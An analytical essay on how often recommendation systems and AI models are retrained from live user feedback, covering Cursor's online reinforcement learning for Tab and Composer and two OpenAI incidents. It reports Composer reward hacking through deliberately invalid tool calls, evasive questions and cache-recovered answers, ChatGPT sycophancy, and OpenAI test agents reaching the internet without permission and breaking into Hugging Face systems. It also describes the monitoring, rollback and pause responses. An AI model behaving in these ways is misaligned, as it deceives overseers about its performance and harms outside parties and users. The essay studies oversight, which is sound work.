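| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 | 0.37 |

Cutting the delay from five hours to one hour gained 0.12 points, and cutting it from one hour to 30 minutes gained 0.02. Both cuts gained about the same amount per hour removed (0.03 to 0.04 points). If that rate holds all the way down, eliminating the last 30 minutes would add only another 0.02 points.

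An ad-ranking model also lost accuracy steadily when it was not updated. In *X-split Argus* (2026), its lead over the existing system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points per day, over gaps of up to four days between updates.

When the loss is steady, each halving of the interval gains half as much as the last but requires more copying. *Ekko* (Sima, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system at the Chinese company Tencent that serves more than a billion people a day. In one of its busiest models, 4.3% of the parameters (the numbers that make up the model) changed in ten minutes and about 10% in an hour. Copying the changed parameters every ten minutes would therefore transfer an amount equal to about 26% of the model each hour, compared with 10% for a single hourly copy.

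Very small gains in accuracy can still be worth pursuing at this scale. *QuickUpdate* (Matam, Ramezani et al., 2024) reports that one of Meta's largest models lost more than 0.6% of its accuracy after seven hours without an update. The paper sets the largest acceptable loss at 0.01%. If the loss built up evenly, the model would pass that limit after about seven minutes.

Tests on real users show larger benefits than the replay. Over 15 days, Sima and colleagues compared Tencent's normal short-video model with one that received its training data 20 minutes late. The normal model's recommendations contained 3.8% more videos less than an hour old, and its users spent 1.7% more time browsing. The replayed advertising data could not have captured this effect, because it contains only advertisements that an earlier system had chosen to display.

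Liu and colleagues also tested online training live on one of ByteDance's advertising models. It improved the score by 14% to 18% on each of seven days, compared with about 0.5% in the replay. They don't explain the gap or report how old the batch model was. They also didn't compare different online intervals, so the test is strong evidence for online training but provides little evidence on whether updates should come every minute or every hour.

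Competition therefore pushes companies to shorten the interval, but less strongly than in stock trading. A trading firm that is ten microseconds late loses the whole trade, whereas a video service that learns a minute later than its rival makes slightly worse recommendations. A company has reason to shorten the interval until the next cut costs more than it earns, and cheaper copying makes shorter intervals profitable.

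### What keeps the interval above zero

Yandex Music, a Russian streaming service, groups a listener's plays, skips and likes into sessions. It waits at least 15 minutes for this feedback to arrive before training its recommendation model on it. According to the *Sona Technical Report* (2026), the service releases a new version of the model every 10 minutes. Half of all user actions reach the released model within 45 minutes, and waiting for feedback and for the next release accounts for most of that time.

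Purchases take much longer, sometimes coming hours or even weeks after a user first responds to an advertisement (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *Addressing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Influence Functions*). If nobody has bought the product after ten minutes, the advertisement may have failed or a buyer may still be deciding. Training immediately would count many future purchases as failures, but waiting for the final result would leave the model out of date. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) describes the usual compromise of training on the incomplete results and correcting for the missing purchases. Monolith's joiner keeps old requests on disk so that it can match them with purchases made days later.

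A recommendation model can change faster than its updates can be copied. In *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate that sending a tenth of a 200-terabyte model over a fast data-centre network takes more than 26 minutes. In a ByteDance model they studied, more than a tenth of the embeddings changed every ten minutes. A 200-terabyte model that changed at that rate would fall further behind with every copy.

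Engineers have found several ways to get model updates to ranking servers faster. Matam and colleagues copy only the embeddings that changed most in recent training. Sending the top 10% kept the accuracy loss below 0.005% for ten hours. At Tencent, servers pass changes to one another instead of waiting for a central machine, so an update reaches every data centre in an average of 2.4 seconds. Yu and colleagues propose training small corrections on the ranking servers, which would avoid most of the copying and bring the delay below a second.

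Backing up every update would also take a lot of computing resources, but Liu and colleagues found that Monolith could tolerate losing some updates, so they save the training copy of the model only once a day. In their example, 1,000 machines store the model for 15 million daily users, and one machine fails every ten days. Each failure loses up to a day of feedback from about 15,000 users, or 0.1% of daily users.

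### From daily retraining to seconds

*Practical Lessons from Predicting Clicks on Ads at Facebook* (2014) recommended retraining at least daily, but found that fresher data helped much less than better information about users and advertisements. According to Meta's *Model Freshness Systems at Scale* (2025), the company's model updates took three to six hours to reach users by 2021. Meta cut this to 10 to 30 minutes by 2023 and to about a minute from 2024.

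In *Memory Layer*, Na, Yin and colleagues (2026) report a further cut in delay for Reels, Instagram's short videos. Since late 2025, new embeddings for videos have reached the ranking servers in about 20 seconds instead of about five minutes. In a test, views of videos less than five minutes old more than doubled, but speed was only one of several changes. The new system also scores every video, including new ones that the old system often couldn't score at all.

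Other platforms still update their models daily. *GenPage* (2026) describes daily updates to the model behind the Netflix homepage between larger retraining runs, because retraining from scratch every day would cost too much. *Decoupled Entity Representation Learning for Pinterest Ads Ranking* (2025) also uses daily training. By contrast, *Generative End-to-end Ad Retrieval at Douyin* (2026) describes continuous training for advertisements on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app.

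| System | Interval or delay | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram Reels | About 20 seconds | From a training step to the ranking servers, for video embeddings |
| Douyin advertisements | Minutes | Time between refreshes of the index of advertisements |
| Yandex Music | 45 minutes (median) | From a user's action to the release of a model trained on it |
| Netflix homepage | One day | Time between updates |
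| Pinterest advertisements | One day | Time between updates |
| *X-split Argus* | One to two days | Age of the newest training data when the model makes a prediction |

A service that updates its model slowly can still respond to what a user did a minute ago, because the model can take recent actions as input without any change to its weights. For example, if a listener skips three jazz tracks, the next request can include those skips. *X-split Argus* uses up-to-date histories in this way between its daily updates. Faster training matters most for new videos and advertisements, because the model has learned almost nothing about them.

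### Who checks an update

In the fastest systems, nobody reviews individual updates. People choose what the model should predict and how much weight each prediction gets in the ranking, for example how many minutes of viewing are worth as much as one like. Part of this choice can also be automated. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes a program at Pinterest that picks the weights for each request from a fixed set of options. It learns from at most 1.25% of requests, for which the system picks the weights at random.

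People also decide how much automatic checking an update needs, and Meta offers its teams three levels. The most careful level tests a model for tens of minutes, installs it on a tenth of the machines and monitors them for 15 minutes before continuing. A lighter version takes a few minutes. The fastest runs only basic checks, sends the update at once and relies on a quick rollback if something goes wrong. Meta acknowledges that this last option assumes failures are rare and that the benefits of faster updates outweigh the damage from failures.

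Tencent's system also skips the usual tests before release. It sends less than 1% of users to a second model trained on data several minutes older, and a program restores an earlier version if the current model performs worse. In one trial, going back one minute took 6.4 seconds, compared with 19 minutes for reloading the whole model. That excludes the time needed to detect the fault, which includes waiting for enough data to make a reliable comparison. The comparison could also miss a slow decline, because the older model would develop the same faults a few minutes later.

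Less frequent updates leave more time to check a model before it goes live. *Trinity* (2026) describes a rule under which a daily update goes live only if it ranks items better than the current model and its predicted click rates stay close to the real ones. At the streaming service Disney+, engineers test each new model on invented users of different ages, regions and tastes, and the system blocks any model that fails (*DRanker*, 2026).

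Staff mostly judge the results through tests on groups of users. During a 15-day test, a model that updates every minute goes through 21,600 versions, so the test evaluates the method of updating rather than any particular version. It also detects only what the company measures. If a change harmed users but made them watch longer, it would look like an improvement in a test based on viewing time.

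The short interval matters most when an error reinforces itself. If fake accounts click on a fraudulent advertisement, a model updated every minute soon shows it to more people, and clicks from real users raise its ranking further. With daily retraining, staff would have until the next update to remove the fake clicks. A fast system has to filter them out before training, as Yandex Music does with suspected fraud and bots. Yandex also excludes data from users who received recommendations from experimental models, so that those recommendations don't influence the main model.

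None of these papers or company reports describes an update that harmed users faster than staff could respond. Their evidence is limited, because most were written by the companies' own engineers to explain how well their systems work. Tencent's 6.4-second rollback was a planned trial that engineers triggered themselves, so it doesn't show how quickly the system would detect a real fault.

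## A coding model retrained on its users every few hours

Large language models usually learn from their users far more slowly than a video feed does. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual practice, in which developers train a model on human annotations or in simulated environments, then deploy it as a finished product that learns nothing from its own work. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, instead released new versions of two of its models several times a day and trained each version on users' reactions to the previous one.

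### Tab's two-hour round

Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It runs whenever they type a character or move the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025).

They explain the training with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, or p − 0.25. This is better than showing nothing only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, so the model learns when to show nothing as well as what to suggest.

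Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor reports that the resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If they used to accept 25 out of every 100, they would now accept about 25 out of 79, and the number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 75 to 54.

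### Why the method rewards speed

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates how to change the model's weights, θ, from this formula:

∇J(θ) = average of [ R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

J is the average reward, and ∇ stands for the change in the weights that would increase a quantity fastest. s is the state of the user's code, a is the action the model took, R is the reward it earned, and π(a | s) is the probability the model gave that action.

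The average must cover actions chosen by the model with its current weights. Engineers call such data on-policy. An update changes the weights, so the existing logs then describe the previous version of the model. Suppose users reject suggestions because they are too long, and an update shortens them to the right length. The old logs still contain the rejections of long suggestions, so a second update on the same logs would make suggestions too short. Late corrections cause this kind of overshoot in any feedback system. Engineers can reweight old data to account for the difference between versions, but the estimate gets less reliable as that difference grows.

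To get fresh data, Cursor has to release the new version and see how people respond. Weekly releases would allow one fully on-policy step a week, while a five-hour cycle allows about 34. Recommendation systems gain from fast updates mainly because new videos and ads keep arriving, but policy-gradient training on live data would benefit from fast releases even if nothing in the outside world changed.

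### Composer's five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, carries out whole tasks and learns mostly in simulation. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on coding tasks in copies of real Cursor sessions, with the same tools that users' agents have. But the simulated sessions lack a realistic user, who is much harder to imitate than a computer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a further stage in which Composer trains on real sessions, with each cycle taking about five hours.

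1. **Collect.** Cursor gathers billions of tokens (fragments of words or code) from people's sessions with the current version.
2. **Score.** Programs turn the users' responses into rewards.
3. **Update.** The training system calculates how to adjust all the weights and changes them.
4. **Check.** The new version runs through a set of tests, to make sure that it has not become significantly worse.
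5. **Release.** If the results are good, the version goes live for people who use Auto, a setting that lets Cursor choose the model.

Copying the model probably takes little of the five hours, though Jackson and colleagues don't say how the time divides among these stages. Composer 2 has about a trillion parameters, but the changes from one step of its simulated training compress to a few gigabytes. An engineer at Cursor's supplier Fireworks said the transfer usually takes under a minute, plus a pause of perhaps 30 seconds to swap the weights. He was speaking on Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, recorded a few weeks after the model's release. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said that live training uses the same technology.

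Collecting enough feedback is harder with real users than in simulation. In simulation, the model can attempt one task 16 or 128 times, and the training program compares the attempts. A real user gives it one attempt, so the signal is noisier and each training step needs a very large batch of sessions. Cassano called the live method inefficient because processors sit idle while the data comes in. A simulated training step takes 5 to 15 minutes, so 20 to 60 steps would fit into one live cycle.

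The tests have to fit into the same five hours. They include CursorBench, a collection of tasks from the company's own engineers in which the median solution changes 181 lines of code. Computers can run many tasks side by side, so the time limit is not much of an obstacle. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that a later version, Composer 2.5, needed an average of 6.7 minutes per task on an outside benchmark. But no five-hour check can find code that works today and becomes hard to maintain next year. Cassano also said that a model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then behaves differently. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence of how the version will behave with users.

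Jackson and colleagues do not say whether a person approves each release. Approving nearly five releases a day, some of them at night, would be demanding.

### What the company says it gained

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by giving different groups of users different versions. Agent edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%.

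The company reported these figures itself, without a sample size, duration or margin of error. The measures also resemble the rewards, which come partly from Composer's edits and partly from how users respond. The test therefore shows that training changed the behavior it targeted, but not whether the code itself was better.

The gains look small beside those from Composer's other training. Between Composer 1.5 and Composer 2, the CursorBench score rose from 44.2 to 61.3. Live training can't replace that other training, because people won't use a bad model, so it would get no feedback to learn from. Live training refines a model that is already good, which also limits how much damage one update is likely to do.

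### Broken tool calls and convenient questions

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Jackson and colleagues report two cases from Composer's live training.

Composer works by issuing tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format to read a file or run a command. Cursor's training program discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then began to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward for failing.

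Training could have produced the broken calls without any plan by the model, although the company describes them as deliberate. When training punishes a failure, the action that led to it becomes less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, so actions that training never punishes become more likely, including broken calls on hard tasks.

The trick also inflates the company's measure of how well its model performs. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure −1. If Composer succeeds on 70 tasks out of 100, its average score is 0.4. If 20 of the 30 failures turn into broken calls and drop out of the data, the average over the remaining 80 tasks is 0.75, although Composer has solved no more tasks than before. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures, but doesn't explain in its account how staff found it.

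In the other case, Composer asked questions to avoid risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by not editing. Asking is often right, since many requests are ambiguous and an over-eager agent may change code that the user wanted left alone. But nothing in the reward would eventually make asking another question worse than attempting the edit, so without intervention Composer would have edited less and less. Staff noticed because they were tracking how often it made edits, and they changed the reward function until the rate stabilised.

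Tab's reward has a similar asymmetry, but an intentional one. The model is not penalized for showing no suggestion, and Cursor counted the 21% drop in suggestions as a success. The same tendency to hold back is a fault in an agent whose user has asked for a change. The decline looks the same on a chart in both cases, so judging it requires someone who knows what the product is for.

A slow drift of this kind can also pass every check before release. If each version made 1% fewer edits than the last, a test that compared neighbouring versions would detect almost no change, but after a week and 34 versions the edit rate would be down by 29%. Comparing the new version with a fixed older one would reveal the drift. The size of the drift depends on how many updates go out before people work out what is wrong, which is the same delay condition that applied to the spam filter.

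### Can users catch a cheating model?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but is also more likely to be caught. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark contradicts it. Real users want their work done and will object when the model cheats, so their complaints are in effect bug reports.

This argument has some merit. A user who asks for an edit and gets a question for the fifth time will be annoyed, and a simulated test suite won't be. But that annoyance helps only if it affects a measurement that someone checks, and neither case shows users catching the cheat. In one, the training program was discarding the sessions with broken calls. In the other, staff noticed the excess questions through a statistic they had chosen to monitor.

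Cheating can also be detected in simulation if someone looks for it, and Cursor has caught plenty. While training Composer 2.5, it found that the model had recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file and, in another task, had decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party API (the set of commands other programs use to interact with a piece of software). Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that staff found and diagnosed these problems with the help of monitoring tools built on AI agents.

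The larger difficulty is cheating that users approve of. Jackson and colleagues point out that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. But a reward that arrives within hours can only capture what users notice within hours. If users don't notice a security hole in an edit, they keep the edit, and it counts as a success. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues described earlier, people working with a coding agent fixed only 28 of 71 faults that the visible checks had missed. If Composer's users did no better, they would keep most such faults, and the next version would learn from their approval. A tidy summary that left out a failed test could also earn approval.

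In an experiment at Meta, users rewarded behavior they probably should not have. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a program to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would receive a heart emoji, and used its predictions as a reward alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions on the public. The version with a moderate weight on hearts received 9.7% more hearts than the one without the heart reward, and the version with the heaviest weight received 28% more. But the heavier weight also lowered the helpfulness score further, and when they made the heart reward too strong, the chatbot began ending conversations with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which few users would report as a bug.

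Rewarding hearts also conflicted with safety. People seldom react warmly to a refusal, so the program sometimes gave correct refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried filtering these examples out of its training data, but this had little effect, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered people, even though users had liked it in tests.

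User feedback also leaves out the people who don't give it. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, and the hearts clustered in certain kinds of conversation, such as companionship and personal writing. In Cursor, a programmer who gives up on Composer and switches to another model stops supplying complaints about Composer.

To find faults that users like, a company needs evidence that doesn't depend on their approval, such as security scans or a careful review of a sample of accepted code some weeks later. This evidence takes time to gather, and by the time a one-month review was finished, Composer would be more than 140 versions further on.

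### Longer tasks, later feedback

| | Tab (September 2025) | Composer (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the user judges | One suggested edit | The agent's work on a request |
| When most feedback arrives | Within seconds | Within an hour |
| Time per round | 1.5 to 2 hours | About 5 hours |
| Rounds per day | 12 to 16 | About 5 |

Composer, the more capable system, has a longer cycle than Tab. Two models from one company are too few to establish a rule, and Composer is also much larger than Tab, which has to respond almost instantly. But one reason to expect the pattern to continue is that a user can't judge a task before the agent has finished it. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Cassano said that Cursor was trying to shorten the cycle for now but would have to lengthen it again as the model took on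 longer tasks.

Suppose Composer's five-hour cycle includes one hour of waiting for users and four hours of everything else. If the typical task took eight hours, the cycle would take at least 12 hours, and faster computers could shorten only the four not spent waiting. Longer tasks also produce fewer user judgements. A ten-hour task may generate as much text as ten one-hour tasks, but it produces one judgement instead of ten. Jackson and colleagues think that judgement would be clearer, because the user evaluates a complete result.

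It would also be harder to learn from. If an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist and then makes hundreds of correct calls, the mistake hardly affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore added feedback at the point of the mistake. The training program inserts a hint into the record of the session, such as a list of available tools, and measures how the model's probabilities change. It then trains the model to respond that way without the hint. This correction doesn't have to wait for a user, so the model can get quick feedback on a bad tool call even when feedback on the whole project is slow.

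A company can also avoid the wait by continuing to train while long tasks are still running, as Cursor does in simulation, if it accepts slightly out-of-date data. Another way is to split up the work. In October 2026 Cursor introduced Projects, which *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta* describes as keeping track of months of work and delegating tasks to thousands of sub-agents. Feedback on a whole project might take months, but each sub-agent's piece could be judged the same day, at least on whether it runs.

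So more capable agents may lengthen the update cycle, contrary to the prediction that automation will shorten every stage. Overseers would not necessarily gain time, because if users check an agent's work once a day instead of once an hour, the company also hears about faults later. The response time and the cycle would grow together, so the same number of updates would occur between a fault and its correction. Each version would also do more work before anyone judged it.

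### Since March 2026

Cursor's more recent accounts emphasize the five-hour loop less. Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, learned from 25 times as many artificial tasks as Composer 2. In AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson describes a slower route for user feedback. Cursor classifies the weaknesses that ratings and comments expose. It uses these, along with tests on groups of users, to design better evaluations and harder training tasks for a later model, so people decide what a complaint means before it affects the weights.

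SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). The editor has been called Grok Build since 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes training on curated and model-generated data, followed by reinforcement learning. It is unclear whether the five-hourly releases continue.

Other developers have reasons to retrain less often. For Meta's version, Han and colleagues trained on stored reactions rather than in a continuous loop, and one round of training took one to two days on 256 processors, before any test on users. Most companies also can't see what happens to a model's work, because the work is done on the customer's machines. Cursor can check whether an edit is still there because it owns the editor.

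Researchers are trying to make the method more widely available. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* rebuilds a loop like Tab's in an open-source editor and counts a suggestion as rejected if the user doesn't accept it within ten seconds. *CLaaS* (2026) proposes a service that trains on an agent's live sessions and loads each update into the running model.

Learning from ordinary conversation is harder because people's reactions have to be interpreted. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) says that effective methods for learning directly from conversations are still lacking, and proposes comparing a model's reply with the one it would have given had it already seen the user's next message. But *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one such message can imply several changes that apply in different circumstances, or give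 no reliable basis for changing the model at all.

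## Two failures at OpenAI and how long they took to stop

OpenAI has published dated accounts of two of its failures. In April 2025 an update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and in July 2026 AI agents that the company was testing broke into other organisations' systems. The dates in these accounts show how long staff took to notice each problem, decide what to do and make the correction take effect.

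### Four days of flattery

The April update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the dates of the release and rollback, and press reports from that week describe the complaints.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, users start to complain, and chief executive Sam Altman admits that the model "glazes" (flatters) too much |
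| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI decides to withdraw the update and, late that night, changes the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation |
| Monday 28 April | The rollback begins |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback is complete for free users, with paying users to follow later that day |

OpenAI noticed the problem within about a day, took two more days to decide on a correction and needed another two to finish it, so human reaction speed was not the obstacle. PC Gamer (2025) dates Altman's admission to the day the release was completed, but the company spent the weekend monitoring usage and feedback before it acted. It then spread the rollback over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The new instructions partly fixed the problem sooner, though OpenAI later acknowledged that such instructions change a model's behaviour less than retraining does.

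Four days was short compared with the update cycle. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, roughly one every ten weeks. If OpenAI had released a version every five hours, as Cursor did with Composer, it would have released about 19 versions in those four days, and each could have been trained on users' ratings of the flattering responses.

### How user ratings outweighed the main reward

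OpenAI trains these updates by reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for correctness, helpfulness and safety, among other things. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Once ratings count for more than a third, training favours the flattering reply even though the main reward still gives the honest one a higher score.

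OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that changes to ChatGPT's memory might have contributed. But *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, also reports that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to exchanges that users liked.

### Why tests did not stop the release

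The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI also tried the update on a small group of users, who preferred its replies and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back every day.

A journalist quoted in Nolan (2025), *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*, suggested why those users liked the flattery that others soon hated. People may prefer a flattering reply when they compare two answers side by side, but tire of constant flattery. If so, running the trial for longer might have revealed the problem, while adding more users would not.

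The warning OpenAI received came from its expert testers, some of whom said the model felt slightly off. Managers weighed that impression against good scores and satisfied users, and released the update. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. If they are right, people inside OpenAI noticed the fault before the release, and a different decision then would have mattered more than a faster reaction afterwards.

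### The restored version had the same fault

OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March that also flattered people. Altman had said that week that the "last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because that would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

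A rollback therefore loses more with each useful change made since the last sound version. OpenAI removed the worst of the flattery in four days, but the rest remained for months. In March, Altman had received odd emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had, and he had asked colleagues to look into them. GPT-5, a clearly less sycophantic default model, arrived on 7 August, more than four months after those emails.

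Some of the harm in that period may have been irreversible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. The count isn't limited to the versions from March and April, and we can't tell from it how many of these crises a less flattering model would have prevented.

### Which promises OpenAI kept

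After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to explain even small updates publicly. It also promised to block a launch over bad behaviour "even when metrics like A/B testing look good" (A/B testing compares versions on different groups of users).

There is good evidence that OpenAI kept the first promise. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on a test of sycophancy in conversations like those of real users, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. In early trials, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

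OpenAI has also published more about routine updates. In October 2025 it released safety results for a change to ChatGPT's default model. *GPT-5.6* (2026) compares versions from May, June and August of that year. But the August document has no section on sycophancy, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the improvement has lasted.

It also raises doubts about the promise to block launches. In long, deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 3.3% in the June version to 9.9% in the August one. OpenAI released the August version because it had seen no such increase in trials with real users, and said it would investigate the difference. As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to a reassuring result from users than to a warning from another test. But the 2026 trials measured harmful replies, not just user satisfaction,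 the August version still did better on the self-harm test than the May one, and OpenAI disclosed the decline itself.

The commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the company was facing its strongest competition ever, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Eight days until the alarm

The second incident happened while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents with some safeguards deliberately switched off. The agents reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026.

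| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to a test in progress, and they decide that it can continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find a serious breach of an internal system and take it offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise systems at Hugging Face |
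| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | An alert reaches OpenAI at 12:03 UTC, and staff begin to stop the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in, informs Hugging Face and begins wider containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

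| Part of the response | GPT-4o update | Agents under test |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | About a day | Eight days from the first compromise |
| Decide | About two days | Five and a half hours from the alert to the first stopped test |
| Take effect | About two days | Four days to shut down nearly all work with the internal research model mainly responsible and others in its family, and ten to find and stop the last checkpoint |

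OpenAI acted much faster in July 2026 once it knew something was wrong, but by then Hugging Face had already been harmed. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself and, as Tom's Hardware reports, ended it two days later. OpenAI could only limit further damage, including in its own network, where agents were still active on 19 July.

The eight-day figure also makes OpenAI's response look faster than it was, because it counts from the first compromise and leaves out the earlier warnings. The alert of 19 July came almost eight weeks after the late-May sighting and 22 days after 27 June, when staff traced an alert to the tests and let them continue. Measured from those dates, most of the delay came from misjudging the evidence. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded earlier to some of the early signals, and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood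 their significance in early July. The decision of 27 June is hard to judge without knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the incident independently, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. The dates of the earlier warnings and the company's response therefore come mainly from OpenAI's own account.

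### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI had previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, so some agents with access to tools ran unmonitored. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes broader monitoring, in which programs watch the models continuously and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

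If everyone follows the rule, a pause comes about an hour after detection, whereas on 19 July the first stop came five and a half hours after the alert. The change of default may matter more than the speed. Staff let the June test continue because they saw no need to stop it, but under the new rule uncertainty is a reason to stop. People still have to carry out the pause, and the hour starts only when a monitor detects something, so an undetected incident could still last for days.

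OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. A company under pressure to train faster would have a reason to reduce this ongoing use of computing.

### A pause in part of the research

OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while engineers strengthened the test environments and extended the monitoring. Its announcement on 18 August does not give the start or end date of the pause. The largest planned training run was still on hold that day, but smaller runs, other research and product work continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused part of its development over safety concerns.

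The two-week pause gave engineers time to make repairs but left outsiders little time to judge them. OpenAI's technical report and the independent review both came out on 26 August, after the pause had ended.

On 7 August, OpenAI imposed a further restriction, limiting an unreleased model called Astra to more secure research environments. Astra had not taken part in the break-in at Hugging Face, but early evidence suggested that it might have hacking abilities that OpenAI's safety policy classed as critical. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the computing used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

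These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this computing. Out of every 100 processors, about 15 stopped working on Astra-class models and about 13 of those switched to other models, so total use fell by only around 2%.

On 20 July, by contrast, OpenAI shut down a service that many kinds of training depended on, and the computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply across the company. Researchers could not move their work to another model because the other models needed the same service. The futures exchange's trading halt in the 2010 crash similarly applied to every firm.

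One week of data doesn't rule out other explanations. Teams were still recovering from the July shutdown, so work on other models might have grown anyway. Most of Astra's computing between 20 July and 6 August had also gone into testing the new safeguards. The figures therefore don't show that researchers moved a large amount of ordinary Astra research to other models. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with substitution and matches what its researchers reported.

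### What a partial pause slows down

Whether substitution is a problem depends on the purpose of the pause. If the danger is one model's hacking abilities, it makes sense to restrict that model and let researchers use the computers for weaker models or for safety research. OpenAI said it was moving safety work into the secure environments ahead of other work on Astra.

A partial pause is less effective at giving people more time before the next generation of models. Suppose a new model needs ten weeks of training and, alongside it, twelve weeks of other preparation. A two-week pause in training doesn't delay the release at all, and a four-week pause delays it by only two weeks. Researchers can also test ideas on other models and apply them when the paused work resumes. At OpenAI, the average number of experiments among researchers who ran them reached a record in August 2026, although growth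 in computing and the use of AI agents may explain much of that.

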